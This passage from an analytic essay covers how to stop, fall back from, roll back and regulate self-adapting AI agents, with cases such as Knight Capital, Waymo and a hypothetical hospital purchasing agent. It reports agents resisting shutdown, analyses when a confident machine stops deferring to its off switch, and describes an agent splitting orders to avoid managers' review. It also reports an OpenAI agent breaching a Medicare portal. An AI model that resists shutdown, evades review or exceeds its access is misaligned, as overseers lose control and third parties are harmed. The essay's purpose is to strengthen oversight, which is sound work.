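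If a trading program stops sending orders, its owner still holds shares that may lose value, but the holding stops growing and a person can take an afternoon to sell it. An aircraft whose controller stops in flight may be out of control within seconds, with its tail stuck in its last position.

The purchasing agent falls between these cases, because stopping it is safe for a while. Suppose a hospital has six days' supply of gloves and delivery takes four days. The group has two days to find someone else to place the order. If the hospital has only three days' supply when the agent is stopped, it will run out unless a clerk finds a faster supplier.

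The EU AI Act requires that people overseeing a high-risk system be able to interrupt it with a stop button, or a similar procedure, that brings it to a halt in a safe state. Designing that safe state is harder than adding a button. Gardhouse and colleagues think the Act's oversight duties are ill-suited to agents, which people buy so that they can leave them unsupervised.

### How Knight Capital failed to stop

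On 1 August 2012, the American stockbroker Knight Capital spent 45 minutes trying to find a fault in software that was still trading. Knight lost more than $460 million as a result. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described the incident in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order that Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings.

Knight used a program called SMARS to divide customers' "parent" orders into smaller "child" orders and send them to exchanges. In late July, staff installed new code on the program's eight servers. The code reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on each order, that had once switched on a function called Power Peg. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but never deleted it. In 2005, Knight moved the counter Power Peg used to detect when an order was complete, and nobody had tested Power Peg since.

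A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the installation. When the market opened, seven servers worked correctly, but the eighth read the flag in the old way, started Power Peg and kept sending child orders for parent orders that Knight had already filled. The software turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

The SMARS case is good evidence of how badly people can handle fast software that is misbehaving for reasons they don't yet understand. It is not evidence about the dangers of self-adaptation, because SMARS did not learn or adapt, and the fault came from a mistake people made when they changed it.

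Knight had warnings. Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails containing the words "Power Peg disabled", but these weren't designed as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. At the opening, senior staff saw a large holding build up in an account with a $2 million limit, but that limit wasn't connected to the software that sent the orders. Knight ended up with about $6.65 billion of unwanted positions, including both shares bought and shares sold short. These grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, so at that rate an automatic $2 million limit would have taken effect in about a second.

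Staff then made things worse by trying to undo the update. They removed the new code from the seven servers that had it, which left those servers with Power Peg too. When more orders arrived carrying the flag, all eight servers could misread it.

The SEC concluded that Knight needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. Without it, the technology team looked for the cause while the orders continued. If a system can be stopped safely, operators should stop it before diagnosing the fault. The hospital group could let any duty manager stop the agent without first explaining what is wrong with it, since a needless two-hour pause in ordering gloves would do almost no harm.

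### Market access rules and kill functions

A US rule meant to prevent this kind of loss was already in force. The market access rule, *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to have controls reasonably designed to reject orders that would exceed a preset credit or capital threshold, have an implausible price or size, or look like duplicates. The broker must keep direct authority over the financial controls and review the whole system at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify the system. Knight paid $12 million to settle the charges, in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule.

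The American rule works by refusing orders before they reach the market and doesn't mention a kill switch, but EU law requires one. Under Article 12 of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), a firm that trades by algorithm must be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on any or all trading venues. It must also know which algorithm and which trader or client is responsible for each order. Without that information, it could stop one faulty program only by cancelling all its unexecuted orders.

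The regulation also addresses whether the kill function will work when needed. Compliance staff must always either control it themselves or be able to reach the people who do. Once a year, the firm must test its systems and emergency procedures at twice the highest volume of messages and trades from the previous six months. This test seems wise, given that Knight's monitoring tool fell behind and showed inaccurate figures when volume rose.

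The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) explains in *Kill functionality* (2017) that a firm with several trading systems can combine switches and procedures instead of using a single button for all of them, provided that one decision is enough to withdraw all orders, or any subset, at once.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) requires exchanges to have a kill function too. They must use it, for example, when a member asks them to because it cannot delete its own orders, or when the order book contains erroneous duplicates. The exchange's kill function matters because a fault that makes a program malfunction may also disable the firm's means of stopping it. The hospital group could get similar protection by arranging for its bank to block the agent's payments on request.

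These rules predate the wide use of AI in trading. In February 2026, ESMA (2026) published a briefing for national supervisors that touches on AI. According to the law firm Linklaters, the briefing relies on existing duties. Supervisors should check how firms consider AI in their annual self-assessments, and firms should be able to explain how AI affects their algorithms' decisions.

The kill function in Article 12 cancels only unexecuted orders, so it could not have reversed any of Knight's 4 million completed trades. It also doesn't prevent a program from sending new orders, which is why the regulation separately requires firms to be able to switch off an algorithm when market stress makes that necessary. The hospital group likewise needs its payment system to refuse new orders and its staff to cancel those that suppliers haven't shipped, though neither measure helps with catheters already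 in the storeroom.

### Simplex and the point of no return

When a system can't simply stop, something else has to take over. For aircraft, drones and industrial plants, engineers often use a design called Simplex, which has three parts. An advanced controller runs the system in normal conditions. A baseline controller is less efficient but simple enough for engineers to prove safe. A decision module monitors the system and switches to the baseline before the system reaches a state the baseline can't handle.

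The switching rule can be exact. Let $S$ be the set of safe states and $R$ the smaller set of states from which the baseline controller can keep the system in $S$. Let $F(x)$ be all the states that the system could reach from its present state $x$ before the next check, whatever the advanced controller does. The advanced controller may continue only if

$$F(x) \subseteq R$$

For example, suppose a car is driving towards a barrier at 20 metres per second, and its baseline controller can brake at 5 metres per second squared. It needs

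$$\frac{20^2}{2 \times 5} = 40 \text{ metres}$$

to stop. The decision module checks ten times a second, and between checks the advanced controller could at worst accelerate at 2 metres per second squared. The car would then travel about 2 metres and need 40.8 metres to stop, so the module has to switch at about 43 metres. A car at 39 metres hasn't hit anything and is still in $S$, but it has left $R$, and the baseline controller can no longer save it. A monitor that waited for a visible problem would wait too long.

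Simplex suits self-adapting systems because the proof depends on the baseline controller, the decision module and a model of the car, not on how the advanced controller works. The advanced controller can therefore retune or even rewrite itself without invalidating the proof, as long as it can't change the other parts.

The switch can fail if the model is wrong. If the road is icy and the brakes work half as well, the car needs 80 metres to stop, so switching at 43 metres is too late to avoid the barrier. *RSimplex* (Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, 2018) adds an uncertainty monitor and a second switching rule based on its output. Such a rule can trigger the fallback when the car stops behaving as the model predicts, even if it is still far from the barrier. Having software make the switch also helps. Adams could have disengaged the adaptive controller on the X-15-3, but he was already struggling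 with a misleading instrument and an aircraft pointing the wrong way.

The purchasing agent's baseline could be a fixed rule that orders fourteen days' supply from the contract supplier. If delivery takes five days and the decision module checks stock once a day, the module should switch to this rule when six days' supply remains. That threshold fails if the supplier closes and delivery takes twelve days. A second rule could give the work to a clerk as soon as any delivery takes more than five days, whatever the stock level.

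The baseline must not use anything the agent can change. If its fixed rule took delivery times from the agent's notes, a bad note could disable both the agent and the baseline. Returning control to the agent also needs a stricter condition than switching to the baseline, such as ten days' supply instead of six. Otherwise, control could pass back and forth every morning.

Falling back to the baseline probably increases spending on gloves, so managers may be tempted to lower the threshold to save money. They should treat that as a change to a safety control.

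### A driverless car's minimal-risk stop

A driverless car that can't or shouldn't finish its trip usually falls back by stopping somewhere reasonably safe. SAE International, the engineering association that defines the standard levels of driving automation, calls this stable, stopped state a minimal risk condition. At the two highest levels of automation, the car has to reach it without help from a person.

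Even the lowest available risk may be large. Suppose a car stops in its lane, and the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react and brakes at 6 metres per second squared. That driver needs 30 metres to stop on a city street at 12 metres per second, and 120 metres on a freeway at 30 metres per second. A stop that is only annoying in town can be deadly on a freeway, where the car needs to find a shoulder or an exit before stopping.

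California's action against Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, is a useful test of this kind of fallback. On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. Potter recounts in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that an officer swerved in front of the car to slow it down. On 11 November, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways.

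A minimal-risk stop only works if something triggers it. No fallback kept the three cars out of the closure, whether they didn't recognise it or recognised it and drove in anyway. If a car's decision module relies on the same perception software as its driving controller, both can miss the same row of cones. A fallback therefore needs an independent source of information, such as a feed of planned road closures, although that feed won't include a traffic break that began two minutes ago.

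The DMV imposed a fallback of its own by limiting where the cars could operate. Waymo then paused freeway rides in its other markets too, but kept serving ordinary streets and testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel. Restricting where the cars can go is much gentler than grounding the fleet. It works because passengers can take another road and because the DMV could identify the conditions in which the cars were failing.

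Waymo has a reasonable argument against the restriction. It reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, so if some passengers now drive themselves on the freeway, the restriction could lead to more injuries. Waymo also called the incidents "largely isolated" and said that the one on Route 101 involved no collisions or injuries. But its safety figure covers all its driverless miles, not just those on freeways, and an average over passengers' trips doesn't measure the risk to road workers. The repeated incidents also weaken Waymo's argument. It had paused freeway rides in May, reported more than a dozen incursions into closed work zones, made corrections and resumed. A DMV spokesperson told KQED that the November incidents followed those corrections (*'Hazard to Public Safety': California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations*, 2026).

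Before Waymo's cars return this time, the DMV wants the company to demonstrate that they reliably detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. Restoring a suspended system should depend on evidence like this. A successful software installation and two weeks without incident would be much weaker evidence, since the cars may not have encountered a road closure in that time.

### The off-switch game

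All of these arrangements depend on the system not interfering with them. Researchers have reported that AI agents in tests acted to avoid or delay their own shutdown. A task alone can give an agent a reason to do this, because it can't finish the task if somebody switches it off.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) analyzes when a machine would have a reason not to disable its off switch. The machine in the paper is designed to benefit a person but is uncertain what would do so. It can act, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide whether to switch it off. If the person reliably knows which actions are good, deferring is never worse than acting, because the person blocks only the bad ones.

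Suppose an action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise, and switching off is worth 0. Acting without asking is worth

$$0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times (-10) = 2$$

Now suppose the person makes the wrong decision with probability $e$, whether the action is good or bad. If the machine defers, it gets +10 when the action is good and the person allows it, and −10 when the action is bad and the person allows it by mistake. Deferring is worth

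$$0.6(1-e) \times 10 + 0.4e \times (-10) = 6 - 10e$$

Deferring is therefore better than acting if $e$ is below 0.4. If the person is wrong one time in ten, deferring is worth 5 and acting is worth 2.

If the machine thinks the action is good with probability $p$, the general values are $20p - 10$ for acting and $10p - 10e$ for deferring. When $p$ is above one half, so that acting beats switching off, deferring wins only if

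$$e < 1 - p$$

Deferring is better than acting only if the person's error rate is lower than the machine's estimate of its own. At $p = 0.95$, acting is worth 9 and deferring is worth $9.5 - 10e$, so $e$ must be below 0.05. The machine therefore no longer has a reason to defer to a person who is wrong one time in ten, even though that person's error rate hasn't changed.

This is a serious problem for a system that learns, because learning usually makes it more confident. Permission itself can have this effect. If the machine starts at 0.6 and a person with $e = 0.1$ approves the action, the probability that the action is good rises to

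$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.9}{0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.1} \approx 0.93$$

After one approval, the system no longer has an incentive to ask the person about the same choice again, because asking would be worthwhile only if the person were wrong less than 7% of the time.

This may be appropriate if the machine really is right 95% of the time, since a less accurate person would only get in its way. A car on a freeway, for example, shouldn't stop because a toddler presses a button. But the machine's confidence isn't independent evidence that it is right. Suppose the purchasing agent believes that 95% of its unusual orders are good, but the true figure is still 60%. It will act and get 2 on average, when deferring to a fairly careful manager would have been worth 5. The manager is most needed when the agent overestimates its own accuracy, but that same overestimate leads the agent not to defer.

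Carey (2018) makes a related objection in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*. If programmers misspecify what the machine should be uncertain about, the machine may rule out the true goal from the start. It can then become sure of the wrong goal and ignore a command to shut down. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the general difficulty the problem of fully updated deference. Once a machine has learned everything it thinks it can from people, uncertainty no longer gives it a reason to obey them.

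Delay further weakens the incentive to defer, and the purchasing agent's large orders wait three days for a signature. If waiting lowers the payoff by half a point, then at $p = 0.95$ deferring even to a person who never errs is worth only 9, the same as acting.

The game also describes a machine that calculates the expected benefit to a person and treats that person's decision as information about that benefit. Current AI agents don't generally work that way, so the result is an argument for a certain design and is little help in predicting how a given agent will behave. Uncertainty about people's wishes may make an agent easier to correct, but the hospital group should still put its stop in the payment system, where it works no matter how confident the agent has become.

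### Learning to avoid interruption

An agent can also learn to avoid interruptions without reasoning about them. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a robot that can sort boxes indoors or earn a larger reward by fetching boxes from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person has to switch the robot off and carry it in. The interruptions reduce the reward the robot earns outdoors, so it learns to stay inside, although nobody wanted that.

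Their remedy is to make the agent learn as if the interruptions would never happen again. Some learning methods already do this. Q-learning, the method used in the pricing simulations, is one of them, because it judges a situation by the best action available in it. A similar method called Sarsa is not, because it judges a situation by the action taken next, even if a person forced that action.

The difference could matter to the purchasing agent. Suppose a large order is worth 10 if it goes ahead and 0 if a manager pauses it, and the manager pauses half of such orders. If the agent splits the order, the group loses a bulk discount and the purchase is worth only 7, but nobody pauses the smaller orders.

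| Learning method | Learned value of a large order | Value of splitting it | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarsa | $0.5 \times 10 + 0.5 \times 0 = 5$ | 7 | Splits the order |
| Q-learning | $\max(10, 0) = 10$ | 7 | Places the large order |

Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that a small change makes Sarsa so too. The result requires the agent to keep getting enough chances to try its actions without interruption, and it describes what the agent learns in the long run. It covers temporary pauses and doesn't establish what a capable planner would do about a permanent shutdown.

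A more practical objection is that people often interrupt for a good reason. If the manager pauses large orders because they are wasteful, an agent that learns nothing from pauses will keep proposing them. Designers have to let the agent learn that an order was bad without letting it learn from the time lost to the pause. The manager could record a reason for each pause, and the provider could then train the agent on the reason and leave out the delay.

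This separation is easy to miss when the purchasing agent is retrained each month. If the provider scores orders by how soon they arrive, every paused order counts as a failure, and the new model learns to avoid involving managers. Removing paused orders from the data helps, but it leaves only the orders that nobody questioned, so the data overstates how well the model performs.

### What a rollback restores

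After a stop or a fallback, the group still has a faulty agent. Restoring an earlier version may not fully repair it. In Tallam's experiment, an agent kept much of its changed behaviour after getting its old self-description back.

The experiment used GPT-4.1 mini as the agent and GPT-4.1 as the judge. The original self-description called for careful answers that stated any uncertainty, while the edited one called for short, decisive answers with few caveats. In the memory phase, the agent met users who rewarded speed and confidence, and it decided which of these interactions to store. Tallam then gave it five ambiguous tasks, such as handling a suspicious payment or deciding, with incomplete data, whether to install a security patch.

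| Condition | Hasty, decisive style | Thoroughness | Match with its current description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original description, no memories | 2.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Edited description, no memories | 7.0 | 4.4 | 7.0 |
| Edited description, with memories | 7.0 | 3.8 | 7.0 |
| Original description restored, memories kept | 5.4 | 4.0 | 3.6 |

The earlier ratio of 0.68 comes from the style scores. The last column is perhaps more worrying for an inspector, because after the rollback the file described a careful agent, but the agent no longer behaved as described.

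Tallam calls this small experiment preliminary and ran a larger pilot with models from two companies, ten tasks and no AI judge. Tallam measured how far each answer had moved from the original agent's answer. On a measure of meaning, the rollback left 78% of that distance for one model and 80% for the other.

Those figures are hard to interpret. The stored memories were 50 generic technical questions and answers, unrelated to the tasks, and almost any addition to a prompt changes the wording of a reply. Tallam acknowledges that the pilot can't separate a lasting change in behaviour from this ordinary sensitivity.

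The rollback in the first experiment failed because it was partial, which suggests that a complete one could work. In an agent like this one, the model's weights stay fixed and everything else is text, so restoring the old description and clearing the memories would give the model exactly the same input as before. The group should therefore save all the purchasing agent's layers together, as one dated set, and restore them together. It will need the provider's help to save and restore the model weights.

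A complete rollback to February would also delete everything useful the agent has learned since then, such as the fact that a supplier closed in April. Knight's attempt to undo its update failed for a similar reason. The firm restored the old code, but customers' orders now carried a flag with a new meaning. A version is approved for particular conditions, so the group should run the restored one through the current tests before letting it order anything. A clerk or the fixed ordering rule can do the work in the meantime.

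### Copies and descendants

A bad update may also spread before anyone notices it. In the earlier saline example, a January note about one urgent order had become a rule at all six hospitals by April. Suppose the group discovers this in early June. By then, staff can read seven items derived from the note, the general statement from February and six routines. The four models retrained from February to May may also have learned from the expensive orders.

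The group needs a record of what each item came from. Staff can then trace everything derived from the January note, directly or through other items. They should suspend all of it first, then check each item, because some may be sound. For the models, which are the hardest part, the provider can either return to January's model or retrain from it without the affected orders.

Backups are also copies. If a disk fails in July and IT staff restore the files from May, all six routines return. Overlooking one copy can be enough for old code to run again, as happened on Knight's eighth server.

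There is little evidence on how well such repairs work. Chen and colleagues found that research on self-evolving agents concentrates on keeping bad information out and containing it locally, and that few studies repair the descendants or test the agent after it starts adapting again. They also point out that an attacker needs only one path that works, whereas a repair has to cover every place where the influence could become active again. Blocking one expensive saline order proves that the block works, but the routine that produced the order may remain.

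Even a perfect rollback can fail later if the cause remains. Suppose the group restores a version of the agent from before it learned to split orders. Large orders still wait three days for a signature and the provider still rewards early delivery, so the agent may well learn to split orders again. The group has to shorten the wait, change the measure of success or have the payment system add up related orders. It should then repeat its tests after the agent has been adapting for a month or two, since a test on the day of the rollback covers only the restored version.

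## Assigning responsibility and outside supervision

Repairing the purchasing agent doesn't help anyone it has already harmed. Suppose the hospital group released the routine that replaces delayed catheters with a cheaper equivalent, although its change plan didn't cover changes of product, and a patient with a latex allergy had a severe reaction to the replacement. No programmer wrote the routine and no manager asked for it, so it isn't obvious who should answer for the harm.

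### Who answers for a routine that nobody programmed

Taking responsibility for the reaction could mean compensating the patient, explaining what happened, fixing the agent or accepting punishment. The same party doesn't have to do all of these. The patient needs compensation soon and can't find out where the routine came from, whereas punishment should wait for evidence of fault.

The provider built an agent that writes its own routines and retrained it on results that rewarded savings. Its natural defence is that it couldn't have foreseen this routine. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines create a "responsibility gap", because their makers cannot predict what they will later do and so cannot fairly be blamed for it. That seems too generous to the provider. It could easily have predicted that the agent would eventually try to change a product, even if it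 couldn't have predicted this routine, and it could have blocked such changes.

The EU's revised product liability directive takes a similar approach. It covers products that go on the market after 9 December 2026 and counts software as a product. Under the directive, courts consider a product's ability to keep learning, among other factors, when deciding whether it is defective. An injured person has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but does not have to prove carelessness.

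The hospital group, as deployer, gave the agent a budget and let it buy things that go into patients. It was also the only party that knew its stock records left out latex. Employers are generally liable for mistakes their staff make at work, even if the employer did nothing wrong, and one could treat the agent like a member of staff. The analogy is imperfect, since a court can't question or fine an agent, but the main reason for the rule applies equally: whoever benefits from delegated work should bear its risks. However, if the hospital group had to pay for everything, the provider would have little reason to fix the agent for its other customers.

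Responsibility could also fall on the user who supplied the experience. Suppose a ward manager once accepted a substitute catheter during a shortage and told the agent it had done well, and the agent built its routine on that remark. The agent might not have developed the routine otherwise. But the manager had assessed one product for one purchase, and had no reason to think the praise would become policy at six hospitals. Blaming the manager would mostly teach staff to stop giving the agent feedback. It would be different if somebody had deliberately given the agent false information.

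Finally, a member of staff approved the routine. That person may well get the blame because their name is the easiest to find in the records, which is the danger Green described in policies that rely on human oversight. Blaming an approver is fair only if they had the information, time and authority to refuse. This approver had a change plan that plainly excluded changes of product. But if they had to read a hundred routines a year alongside another job, much of the fault lies with the managers who set that workload.

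One way to choose among the four is to ask who could have prevented the harm most cheaply, an idea the legal scholar Guido Calabresi developed for accidents in general. The costs here are invented.

| Party | Precaution | Cost | Would it have worked? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | Block changes of product unless the customer allows them | €3,000, once for all customers | Yes |
| Hospital group | Record which stock items contain latex | €40,000 | Yes, and it would also catch clerks' mistakes |
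| Ward manager | Foresee that praise would become a rule | Not practicable | No |
| Approver | Compare the routine with the change plan | Ten minutes | Yes, given the ten minutes |

On these figures, the provider and the hospital group should share the cost, and the ward manager should bear none of it. The hospital group could compensate the patient straight away, because the patient already knows where to find it, and then recover a share from the provider under their contract. If, for example, the provider had blocked changes of product by default and the hospital group had switched the block off, the hospital group should bear most of the cost.

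### Oversight duties under the AI Act

The EU AI Act divides duties between the same two parties in advance, at least for high-risk systems. Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice anomalies, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. They must also be aware of automation bias. The provider can build oversight measures into the system or specify them for the deployer to put in place.

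Article 26 sets a shorter list of duties for deployers. They must follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to people with the right competence, training and authority, monitor the system as the instructions describe, and suspend it if it becomes a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. They must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months.

Gardhouse and colleagues see a gap between the two lists, because the Act doesn't clearly oblige deployers to carry out the oversight measures that providers specify. This reading may be too pessimistic. If the instructions require a trained person to release each new routine, a deployer that skips this step has not followed them. But the gap does exist when the instructions are vague, and a provider that wants to sell an agent as labour-saving has a reason to keep them vague.

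Their other complaint about Article 14 is harder to answer. A system provider often builds on a model from another company. The provider has to help its customers interpret the system's output and detect its failures, but the Act doesn't require the model's developer to disclose enough detail for that. The purchasing agent's provider may not know why a new version of the underlying model has begun to choose one supplier more often.

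Article 14 also doesn't distinguish between overseeing what a system does and overseeing how it changes. A provider could comply by giving managers a good screen for cancelling orders, with no view of the notes and routines behind those orders. The wording is broad enough to cover both kinds of oversight, so standards or guidelines could close this gap without a new law.

### When a deployer becomes a provider

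A deployer takes on the provider's much longer list of duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another AI system so that it becomes high-risk. For example, the hospital group would become a provider if it set its purchasing agent to sort emergency patients by urgency, which is one of the Act's high-risk uses.

It would then need facts about the agent that only the software company has. An amendment adopted in June 2026 requires the original provider to cooperate in such cases. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, that includes handing over technical documentation, describing known limitations and ways the system fails, and giving access for testing. The original provider is exempt if it clearly specified that customers shouldn't turn the system into a high-risk one, and many providers will presumably do so in their terms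 of service.

These rules assume that somebody decided to change the purpose, but a self-adapting agent's purpose could shift gradually without such a decision. During a saline shortage, the purchasing agent might start ranking wards by how sick their patients are, and later rank the patients themselves, without any deployer having modified it. A sensible reading would treat the hospital group as the provider from the moment it knew about the ranking and let it continue, but that gives the group a reason not to check what the agent is doing.

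The European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 help with part of this problem. A general-purpose system counts as high-risk unless its provider consistently excludes high-risk uses in the instructions, contracts and terms of service. A bare disclaimer isn't enough if the same materials indicate that such uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. This puts some pressure on providers to consider whether an agent might end up in high-risk uses, though the classification still depends on how they describe the agent rather than on its behavior.

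### Fixed products, many hands and occasional checks

Gardhouse and colleagues argue more broadly that the Act regulates individual models and systems, when the risk from an agent depends heavily on its surroundings. A purchasing agent with a €100 limit and no access to patient records is fairly harmless, but the same agent is dangerous with a large budget and a connection to the infusion pumps. The Act sorts systems mainly by intended use, which is hard to do even in theory. In a study they cite, experts couldn't conclusively classify nearly 40% of 106 uses of AI.

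California and New York avoid this by attaching duties to the developer instead of the product. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that capable agents from smaller companies may escape these duties. They recommend that lawmakers focus more on the tools and permissions that agents receive, and draw on contract law, tort law and financial regulation, which already govern much of the environment agents operate in.

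The best reply is that a regulator has to test something, and it can't test an environment that doesn't exist yet. Regulating fixed products has worked well in aviation and medicine, and change plans show that a product rule can allow later changes. The product's description could include its permissions. The regulator would then approve this agent with a €10,000 limit and no access to the pumps, and connecting the pumps would count as a modification. That answers much of the criticism for agents in a known job, but not for an agent sold for its ability to connect to anything.

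Gardhouse and colleagues also describe a "many-hands problem", in which several parties shape an agent's behaviour and none of them sees the whole risk. The Act gives duties to model providers, system providers and deployers, but the companies that make the tools an agent uses often fall outside these roles. If a supplier changed the product codes on its ordering page without notice and the purchasing agent bought the wrong catheters, the supplier would have contractual duties at most. When agents from different companies deal with one another, no single party can collect enough information to understand what went wrong. Gardhouse and colleagues suggest that the EU's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, or a similar body could pool the information that companies already report.

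Split responsibility is normal in complex industries. An aircraft has an airframe maker, an engine maker, an airline and a maintenance firm, and the law makes one party answerable for the whole aircraft at each stage. Courts can also let an injured person claim the full amount from any one of several responsible parties, who then dispute their shares among themselves. A patient can therefore be compensated even when responsibility is split. The split is a greater obstacle to prevention, because the party that could fix a fault may never hear about it, and pooled reports would help with this.

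Gardhouse and colleagues' remaining criticism is that companies report to EU authorities mostly before a product goes on sale, then update their documents periodically. If an agent learns, a report can be accurate when the company files it and out of date a month later. They want regulators to be able to monitor agents' behaviour continuously, but doubt that the authorities have the staff. The AI Office reportedly had 125 employees in late 2025, across all its work. METR, a private organisation that tests AI models mainly for risks from autonomous behaviour, had 30 for that work alone and paid its engineers two to six times as much as the AI Office did.

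Continuous supervision by the state would be expensive and, in a hospital, intrusive. Germany's draft law proposed 100 full-time posts for its national authority, which is 22,000 working days a year at 220 days per post. If 10,000 high-risk systems were in use (an invented figure), each would get about two days a year, even if the staff did nothing else. Aviation regulators don't supervise every flight from the cockpit either. A regulator can require the provider and deployer to monitor continuously, inspect their monitoring, and ask for a report when something goes wrong. The Act already lets authorities make unannounced inspections, demand documents and data, and, under some conditions, read source code.

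This reply is persuasive for ordinary systems if the companies' own monitoring works and the reports arrive. It is weaker for the most capable models, where a company may have strong reasons to keep quiet and where some developers have begun to host outside evaluators.

### What an investigator needs to see

When the authorities do investigate, they may learn little from the current version of the agent. By the time anyone links the patient's reaction to the routine, the agent may have rewritten the routine and condensed the note behind it, and the provider may have retrained the model twice, so the authorities need records from the time of the order.

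| Record | What it should contain | What it would show about the catheters |
|---|---|---|
| Version history | Every version of every changeable layer, with dates | Which routine and model placed the order |
| Cause of each change | The notes, results or instructions that led to it, and who or what made it | That the routine came from a remark about one purchase |
| Approvals | Who approved the change, what they saw and which tests it passed | That the approver saw prices and quantities but no materials |
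| Stored state | A copy of the notes, routines, permissions and inputs as they stood when the agent acted | What the agent had to go on that day |

The stored state is the easiest to neglect, because a list of changes seems to make it unnecessary. In principle one can rebuild the state from a complete list, but a single missing entry makes the result wrong. A saved copy also lets the investigator test what influenced the agent. In this invented case, the investigator replays the order 20 times with the ward manager's remark in the notes, and the agent picks the latex catheter 17 times. Without the remark, it picks that catheter only twice, which is good evidence that the remark mattered. The agent's own explanation would be much weaker evidence, since it might be a plausible story made up afterwards.

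The agent must not be able to edit these records, and neither party should hold all of them. The hospital group can keep copies of the notes, routines and orders, while the provider keeps the model versions and training data. The Act requires deployers to keep logs for at least six months, which could be too short. If the agent wrote the note in January and the reaction happened in September, the hospital group could lawfully have deleted the log needed to explain it. The logs should last at least as long as anything the agent derived from them.

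### Incident reporting in aviation and AI

Aviation has spent decades working out how to learn from failures. Under EU Regulation 376/2014, pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers must report certain safety events within 72 hours, even if nobody was hurt. Their employer then has another 72 hours to notify the authority and, if it finds a safety risk, should normally complete its analysis within three months. The regulation protects people who report honest mistakes. In the United States, NASA runs a confidential reporting system, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations if the person reported them within ten days. Separate bodies investigate accidents to prevent future ones, not to assign blame.

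Lawmakers have given AI developers narrower duties.

| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU aviation | Events that endangered an aircraft or could have | 72 hours, then 72 more for the employer | Aviation authority | Binding |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days, less for the gravest cases | National authority | Starts December 2027 at the earliest |
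| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | Serious incidents linked to the model | Without undue delay | AI Office | Binding |
| California | Deaths or injuries from stolen or uncontrolled models, harm from a catastrophic risk, or certain deception of the developer by its model | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services | Binding on frontier developers |
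| New York | Serious safety incidents at large frontier developers | 72 hours | Department of Financial Services | Starts January 2027 |

The biggest difference is in what triggers a report. Aviation collects reports of near misses, which are far more common than crashes and have the same causes, while the AI rules mostly require reports only after serious harm. One reason is that an agent that makes thousands of decisions a day may produce dozens of oddities, and an authority that received reports of them all would learn little. But a rule could require reports of certain kinds of near miss, such as an agent getting past an access control, without requiring one for every oddity.

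The AI rules also require less follow-up on incident reports, and none of them creates an independent investigator like those in aviation. Gardhouse and colleagues note that the provider of a high-risk system must investigate a serious incident but has no specific duty to report its findings. Its duty to report the incident itself depends on a causal link to the system, and with an agent that link may run through a model, a tool and a deployer's settings.

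The hypothetical catheter case would fall outside all of the AI rules. The purchasing agent is probably not high-risk, and its provider is not a frontier developer. The hospital would probably record an allergic reaction, and the catheter maker would find nothing wrong with its product. Another hospital group using the same agent could make the same mistake a month later.

### The Medicare breach

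One case shows how notification works when it is left to the company. In June 2026, OpenAI asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), based on documents the government tabled in parliament, reports that the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or personal information.

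| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaches the portal | 0 |
| 12 August, at the latest | OpenAI's security team documents the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff notice the email | 84 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office has been told | 92 |
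| 23 September | The prime minister announces the breach | 96 |

OpenAI later apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). Smalley and Greig (2026) report in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* that the company had held off because it wanted to investigate and give a full account. That is understandable, but the portal stayed vulnerable in the meantime. Aviation handles the same conflict by asking for a quick first report and a full analysis later.

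A 72-hour deadline counted from 12 August would have expired on 15 August, 57 days after the breach instead of 83. It would not have shortened the 54 days in which OpenAI apparently hadn't noticed what its agent had done. The company found the breach only when another incident, at the AI platform Hugging Face in July, led it to review billions of old training and evaluation runs. A reporting deadline that starts at discovery also gives companies a slight incentive not to look for breaches, so a duty to report needs to come with a duty to monitor. OpenAI has said that its current monitoring would have caught the activity and alerted staff.

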